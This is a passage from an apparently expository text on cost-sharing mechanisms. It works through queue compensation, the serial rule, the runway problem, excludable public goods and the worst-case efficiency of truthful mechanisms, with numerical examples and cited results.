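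### Paying more to those who wait

The minimal transfer rule pays a patient agent half its own loss, however much the other agent gains from going first. Chun's maximal transfer rule instead pays the patient agent half the daily cost of the agent who goes ahead. In the example, the first agent pays 2 to each of the other two, and the second pays 1 to the third. The shares become 8, 3 and 0. Chun and Hokari note that the maximal transfer rule is the decreasing serial rule.

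The two rules correspond to different assumptions about who goes first. In *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024), the optimistic approach values a group as if it went first, and the pessimistic approach values it as if it went last. Under either rule, no group bears more than it would if it went last. Only the minimal rule also ensures that no group bears less than it would if it went first. In the example, the most patient agent loses 1 even if it goes first, but its share under the maximal rule is 0. If its daily cost were 0, it would make a profit of 3 from the others under the maximal rule, even though waiting would do it no harm.

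Bogomolnaia and Moulin describe compromises with a benchmark cost c. The floor for an agent with daily cost x is the smaller of

n·x − (n − 1)·c/2 and x + (n − 1)·c/2.

One interpretation is that everyone starts in the middle of the line and can buy or sell places at a price of c each. The first expression is the agent's net cost if it sells places to move to the back, and the second is its net cost if it buys places to move to the front. With c = 2, the floors in the example are 1, 4 and 6. These add up to 11, so they determine the shares. The most impatient agent pays 2 to move up one place, the most patient receives 2 to move back one, and the third stays in the middle and neither pays nor receives anything.

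### Groups, envy and honesty

Katta and Sethuraman ask whether groups, too, should do at least as well as they would if everyone drew lots for places in the queue. They assume that members of a group could trade the places they draw. Suppose three agents have waiting costs of 12, 12 and 6 per day, counted only for the days before service. The serial shares are 9, 9 and 6, so an agent with a cost of 12 and the one with a cost of 6 bear 15 together. If everyone drew lots and these two could trade places, their expected total would be 14. Shares of 10, 10 and 4 would lower the pair's total to 14.

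This does not lead to a better general rule, however. Katta and Sethuraman construct a case where no division passes this test for every group and also respects the stand-alone floor, even if the floor applies only to single agents. If agents can trade only adjacent places in line, the serial shares always pass. This restriction makes more sense when jobs differ in length, because moving a long job forward would delay outsiders in between.

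The serial rule's freedom from envy does not carry over from the first model either. In the example with costs 1, 2 and 4, the most patient agent bears a share of 2, but it would bear only 1.5 if it had the second place and received the payment of 0.5 that goes with it. Senders at a switch choose their own rates, so each could have had what a smaller sender has. An agent in a queue can claim to be more impatient than it is, but it cannot choose how impatient it is.

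An agent can gain by overstating its cost, because the rule gives each agent half of its stated daily cost for every agent ahead of it. Suppose the most patient agent has a true cost of 1 and two agents ahead of it. If it states a cost of 1.9, it stays in last place but receives 1.9 instead of 1. Katta and Sethuraman assume that everyone can observe the true costs, which is a stronger assumption here than for a switch that can count packets.

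With three or more agents, there are rules that balance the budget and make honest reporting each agent's best strategy. For three agents, one such rule sets the price of a place equal to the middle agent's daily cost. In the example this price is 2, which again gives shares of 1, 4 and 6. No agent can move the price in its favour without ending up in a place that is worse for it. But an agent who did not mind waiting would make a profit of 2 under this rule, so the group has to give up the stand-alone floor to get honest reports.

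## Sharing the cost of a public good or a common capacity

Once a runway is long enough for the largest aircraft, smaller ones can use it at no extra cost, whereas in a queue each agent's use adds to the others' wait. The cost of a facility like the runway depends only on the largest demand, so W(x) = C(max x_i), where C never falls as demand rises and C(0) = 0. Bogomolnaia and Moulin also mention the width of a channel and the computing power of a shared machine.

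The cost of a common capacity, C(largest demand), is submodular whatever the shape of C. Suppose agent i raises its demand from a to b, and the largest of the other demands is m. The cost rises by C(b) − C(a) if m is at most a, by C(b) − C(m) if m is between a and b, and not at all if m is b or more. So the extra cost never rises as the others demand more. For example, the square of the largest demand is submodular, although the square of total demand is supermodular.

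By the theorem on the two bounds, agent i's serial share lies between its unanimity share, C(x_i)/n, and its stand-alone share, C(x_i). Suppose three agents demand capacities of 1, 2 and 4, and C(x) = x². All three split the cost of the first unit, which is 1, so each pays 1/3 for it. Agents 2 and 3 split the additional cost of 3 for the second unit, and agent 3 alone pays the remaining cost of 12.

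| Demand | Unanimity share (floor) | Serial share | Stand-alone share (cap) | In proportion to demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.83 | 4 | 4.57 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 13.83 | 16 | 9.14 |

Charging in proportion to demand makes the two smaller agents pay more than their own facilities would cost. Charging in proportion to stand-alone costs satisfies both bounds, with bills of 0.76, 3.05 and 12.19. But agent 1's bill rises from 0.76 to 0.93 if agent 3 doubles its demand to 8, whereas its serial share stays at 0.33.

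### The runway problem

In 1973, Littlechild and Owen studied how airlines should divide the cost of maintaining a runway. Their method, which Dobzinski and Ovadia describe in *Combinatorial Cost Sharing*, is the serial rule applied to the sizes of the aircraft.

Littlechild and Owen showed that these shares equal the Shapley value, an agent's average added cost over all orders of arrival. The runway consists of sections, each ending at the length some airline's aircraft needs. The first airline to arrive that needs a section pays for it. Each airline that needs the section is equally likely to be the first of them to arrive, so on average they split its cost equally. In the example, agent 1 pays only if it arrives first, which happens a third of the time, so its average payment is 0.33.

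The Shapley value exceeded the unanimity cap in the running example because it doesn't depend on the cost of quantities that no group demands. That problem can't arise here because serving n agents who all have agent i's demand costs C(x_i), the same as serving agent i alone. The unanimity share therefore depends only on the cost of serving an actual agent.

### Caps built around a normal size

For costs of this kind, Bogomolnaia and Moulin find every tight cap. We can measure each type by its stand-alone cost, so that W(x) = max x_i and the types run from 0 to H. The tight caps are then exactly the functions

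p/n + max(0, x_i − p),

with one cap for each benchmark p between 0 and H.

These caps always add up to at least the total cost. If every type is at most p, the basic amounts of p/n add up to p, which is enough. If the largest type is above p, the cap of the agent with that type also includes the rest of the cost. When everyone but agent i has type p, the caps add up to exactly the total cost, so none of them can be lower.

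There are no other tight caps. Let g be any tight cap and let p = n·g(0). A tight cap never falls as the type rises, so g(x_i) is at least p/n. If everyone except agent i has type 0, the others' caps total (n − 1)p/n and all the caps together must cover the bill of x_i. So g(x_i) is also at least x_i − (n − 1)p/n, which equals p/n + x_i − p. Therefore g is never below the cap with benchmark p, and since g is tight, the two are the same.

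Suppose three airlines share the cost of a runway, and airline i needs one that costs x_i, which is at most 6. With p = 0, each airline's cap is its stand-alone cost. With p = 6, no airline pays more than 2, however long a runway it needs. With p = 3, an airline pays at most 1 if x_i is 3 or less, and at most 3 if x_i is 5. Bogomolnaia and Moulin suggest setting p to the normal or existing capacity. If that is 3, an airline that needs exactly 3 always pays 1, because its floor is also 1. Averaging the caps for p = 0 and p = 6 gives x_i/2 + 1, which is a worse compromise because it allows an airline that needs 3 to be charged 2.5.

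The benchmark has a different meaning when the agents share a benefit. Suppose three heirs own a painting that is worth 1, 2 and 4 to them. The third heir should keep it and compensate the others. The serial shares of the benefit are 0.33, 0.83 and 2.83, so the third heir pays 0.33 to the first and 0.83 to the second. Here the stand-alone cap ensures that no heir gains more than the painting is worth to them. Bogomolnaia and Moulin think this cap makes sense if the object has only sentimental value. If the painting has a market price, p could be an estimate of that price.

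The decreasing serial rule implements the cap with p = H. For these costs it is an equal split, because the largest demand determines the cost and lowering the smaller ones saves nothing. With demands of 1, 2 and 4 and C(x) = x², each agent pays 5.33, which is more than agents 1 and 2 would pay on their own.

### Public goods of variable size

An equal split is easier to defend when everyone uses the whole facility. A public good is one that many people can use at once without leaving less for anyone else. If the group also can't keep anyone from using it, the good is non-excludable, so all agents receive the same amount and the group must choose how much to produce.

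In *Serial Cost-Sharing of Excludable Public Goods*, Moulin (1994) studies a mechanism called conservative equal costs. Each agent names the amount it wants, and the group produces the lowest amount named and splits the cost equally. When the cost is convex, no agent or group can gain by misreporting, the mechanism treats agents alike, and everyone takes part voluntarily. Moulin proves that no other mechanism has all of these properties.

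Suppose three agents fund a library of recorded lectures, and q hours of lectures cost q². Each hour is worth 2/3 to agent 1, 2 to agent 2 and 8 to agent 3. If each pays a third of the cost, agent 1 wants 1 hour, agent 2 wants 3 and agent 3 wants 12. The group produces 1 hour and each agent pays 1/3.

If the group can restrict access, it can use the serial rule instead. An agent who stops keeps access to the hours it helped pay for, but not to later ones. Agent 1 stops at 1 hour, as before. Agents 2 and 3 then split the cost of further hours, so each pays q per additional hour when the library has q hours. Agent 2 stops at 2 hours, and agent 3 continues alone to 4.

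| | Lowest request, equal costs | Serial rule with exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hours each agent can use | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Payments | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 1.83, 13.83 |
| Net gains | 0.33, 1.67, 7.67 | 0.33, 2.17, 18.17 |
| Total net gain | 9.67 | 20.67 |

Moulin shows that the serial rule keeps the properties of the equal-cost rule and that everyone prefers the serial rule. In the example, agent 1 is no worse off and the other two gain. The result is still inefficient. The largest possible total gain is 28.44, which requires producing 5.33 hours and giving everyone access to all of them.

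Under the equal-cost rule, the agent with the lowest request gets the amount it likes best. Every other agent wants more, but can change the amount only by requesting less than the lowest request, which would reduce it. A group can raise the amount only if it includes the agent with the lowest request, and that agent would be worse off.

Under the serial rule, an agent's price for the next hour depends only on who is still taking part. Suppose some agents agree to lie, and consider the first one whose lie changes who is taking part. If it stops too early, it gives up hours worth more to it than their price. If it continues too long, it pays more than the extra hours are worth, and the price only rises as costs increase and others stop. Either way it loses, so it would not join the group. It also can't gain by influencing the others after it stops, because its bill is already fixed.

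Without convex costs, the procedure can fail. If the first hour is expensive, an agent may find 10 hours worth paying for but not 1, and so stop before reaching an amount it likes. Dearden (1998), in *Serial cost sharing of excludable public goods*, shows that the serial formula still works for general cost functions if preferences meet a sorting condition: the agents can be ranked so that a higher-ranked agent is always willing to pay more for any given increase. Under this condition, no group of agents can gain by lying to a mechanism that asks for their preferences and applies the formula. It also ensures that no agent envies another and that the stand-alone test holds.

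### A project with only one size

Many projects, such as a bridge or an online course, are either built or not. Suppose one costs 12 however many people use it, and is worth 7, 5 and 3 to agents 1, 2 and 3. The serial rule first offers all three access at 4 each. Agent 3 refuses, so the price for the other two rises to 6. Agent 2 then refuses, which leaves agent 1 to pay 12 for something worth 7, so agent 1 refuses too. The group builds nothing, although the project is worth 15 in total and costs 12.

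Under this rule, every user pays between 4, the unanimity share, and 12, the stand-alone share. The minimum of 4 makes the problem worse, because agent 3 can never get access for less. Prices of 5, 4 and 3 would cover the project's cost and leave nobody worse off. But if prices were based on stated values, agent 1 would have a reason to claim that the project is worth only 5 to it.

Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, prove that no group can gain from lying under such a procedure if nobody's price falls when others drop out. For example, if agent 3 claimed a value of 4, the group would build the project at a price of 4 each. Agents 1 and 2 would gain 3 and 1, but agent 3 would lose 1. The proof does not cover side payments. If agent 1 paid 2 to agent 3, all three would gain from the lie.

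Moulin and Shenker also examine the efficient alternative, which builds the project whenever the values add up to at least the cost and charges each agent the part of the cost that the others' values do not cover. In the example, the agents pay 4, 2 and 0, so someone else has to supply the remaining 6. Apart from ties, this is the only efficient and truthful mechanism that never pays agents and never charges them more than their stated value. The deficit can equal the whole cost, as when agents 1 and 2 both claim a value of 12 and nobody pays anything.

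### How much the equal-price rule can lose

The surplus lost in the example is 3, but with three agents and a cost of 12 the loss can come close to 10. This happens when the agents' values are just below 12, 6 and 4. Each agent refuses the price it faces, so nothing is built even though the values total almost 22.

The loss can't be larger. Suppose the rule serves some number of agents, possibly none, and rank the others from the highest value to the lowest. If it serves nobody, the highest value must be below 12, the second-highest below 6 and the third-highest below 4, since otherwise a group would have accepted the equal price. If it serves one agent, the other two must have values below 6 and 4. Massó, Nicolò and colleagues (2015), in *On Cost Sharing in the Provision of a Binary and Excludable Public Good*, use this argument to show that for n agents the largest loss is

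1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

times the cost. This is half the cost for two agents, 1.93 times the cost for ten and 4.19 times for a hundred.

No bound exists on the share of the surplus that is lost, although one would be more useful. Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009), in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, cite a proof that every truthful mechanism that covers the cost, and collects at most a fixed multiple of it, sometimes builds nothing when building would give a positive surplus. They therefore bound the loss relative to the cost, which still protects most of the surplus when the agents' total value is much greater than the cost. With three agents whose values add up to three times the cost, the equal-price rule always secures at least 58 per cent of the surplus.

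Another measure is social cost, which is the money spent plus the value of the project to everyone who doesn't get access. Under the equal-price rule with n agents, social cost is at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n times the lowest possible amount, or about 1.83 times for three agents.

Without exclusion, the guarantee is much worse. *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2023) shows that if everyone or no one must have access, the ratio is at least n − 1 + 1/n for any truthful mechanism that covers the cost. Suppose the project costs 12 and three agents each value it at just under 12. If the group builds it, at least one agent pays 4 or more. Now lower that agent's value to just under 4. A truthful mechanism must still charge that agent at least 4 for access, so it can't serve the agent and therefore serves nobody. The social cost is nearly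 28 instead of 12. With exclusion, the other two agents could pay 6 each, and only the third agent's value of nearly 4 would be lost.

These are worst cases, and ordinary losses can be smaller. If two agents' values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and the cost, the equal-price rule builds the project a quarter of the time, half as often as is efficient, but secures three quarters of the attainable surplus on average. *Mechanism Design for Public Projects via Neural Networks* (2020) shows that, with two agents, the serial rule maximises the expected number of users if the values' probability density is log-concave, as it is for uniform and normal distributions. With three agents, the density must also never rise with the value. With four, the result covers values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

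The value of exclusion is clearest in large groups. Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, recounts earlier proofs that without exclusion, under mild conditions, the chance that a voluntary group provides a public good falls to zero as the group grows. Dearden shows that with exclusion and a fixed cost, an auction-like mechanism that always balances its budget approaches full efficiency as the group grows. If a thousand people share a cost of 12, a price of about 0.01 each is enough, and it excludes only those who value the project at less than that. The worst-case loss still grows with the group, but it occurs only when people's values fall just below each successive price.

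### Whether another mechanism can lose less

Moulin and Shenker prove that equal prices minimize the worst-case loss among mechanisms that meet five conditions. The mechanisms must cover the cost exactly, prevent groups from gaining by lying, never pay agents, never charge them more than their stated value, and give access to anyone who offers enough. Such mechanisms differ only in how they split the cost among the remaining agents at each stage. The worst-case loss is the largest possible total of the prices that agents refuse as they drop out one by one, minus the cost.

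Under equal prices, this total is 4 + 6 + 12 = 22, whatever the order in which the agents leave. Another method might rank the agents and charge the whole 12 to the highest-ranked one who remains. The total is then 12 if the agents leave from lowest to highest rank, and 36 if they leave from highest to lowest. The average over all orders is 22 for every method, so a method with a total below 22 in some orders must have a total above 22 in others.

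Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues (2018), in *Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?*, drop the requirement about groups and show that equal prices still have the smallest worst-case loss among truthful, deterministic mechanisms that balance the budget and treat equals equally. Truthful mechanisms that may treat equals unequally, choose randomly and balance the budget only approximately can reduce this loss by at most a constant factor.

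For two agents, Massó and colleagues prove that equal prices are optimal among all truthful and voluntary mechanisms that cover the cost, including those that collect a surplus. With three agents, however, they construct a mechanism whose worst loss is 4/5 of the cost, compared with 5/6 under equal prices.

It gets this improvement by changing the prices slightly and sometimes collecting more than the cost. It can also exclude an agent while serving one who values the project less. With values of 4.8, 8.4 and 4, it serves only the second and third agents, whereas equal prices would serve all three at 4 each. Massó and colleagues show that equal prices are optimal again if the mechanism must never exclude an agent while serving one with a lower value, or if no agent may lose access when all values rise or stay the same. They left open whether a mechanism that balances the budget exactly but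 treats equals unequally could do better with three or more agents.

Hashimoto and Saitoh (2015), in *Strategy-proof cost sharing under increasing returns*, also construct truthful rules with a smaller worst-case loss than average-cost pricing, which is the equal-price rule when the cost is fixed. Their rules treat agents alike and are envy-free, but the axioms that characterize them do not include exact budget balance.

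Another weakness of equal prices is that they rely on each agent appearing only once. In the example with values of 7, 5 and 3, suppose agent 1 registers under a second name. The price for four names is 3, and everyone accepts. Agent 1 pays 6 for its two names and gains 1, and agent 2 gains 2. The false name helps here because the group would not otherwise build the project, but it shows that the rule is not truthful when people can invent identities.

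Mazorra proves that, under some technical conditions, any deterministic mechanism that covers the cost and gives nobody a reason to use false names has a worst-case social cost of more than (n + 1)/2 times the lowest possible. For ten agents this bound is 5.5, compared with 2.93 for equal prices. Mazorra also shows that equal prices keep their bound when agents use false names, as long as no agent uses a strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another.

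A group that gives up both voluntary participation and an exactly balanced budget can do much better, even without exclusion. Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, considers mechanisms that build the project exactly when the total value covers the cost, then refund as much of the money collected as possible. An agent's refund must not depend on its own report, so the mechanism cannot base the refund on the actual shortfall between total value and cost. Instead, it replaces the agent's report with one drawn from the others, estimates the shortfall, estimates the error in that estimate, and repeats the process. A small surcharge prevents a deficit.

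Guo proves that the worst-case share of total welfare this secures approaches 1 as the group grows, which settles a question open since 2012. Welfare here includes the money that agents keep if the group doesn't build. The best earlier guarantee for arbitrary values approached only 1/2. The remaining loss shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/ln ln n, and ln ln n is about 3 for a billion agents. Some agents may also have to pay more than the project is worth to them, which never happens under the equal-price rule.
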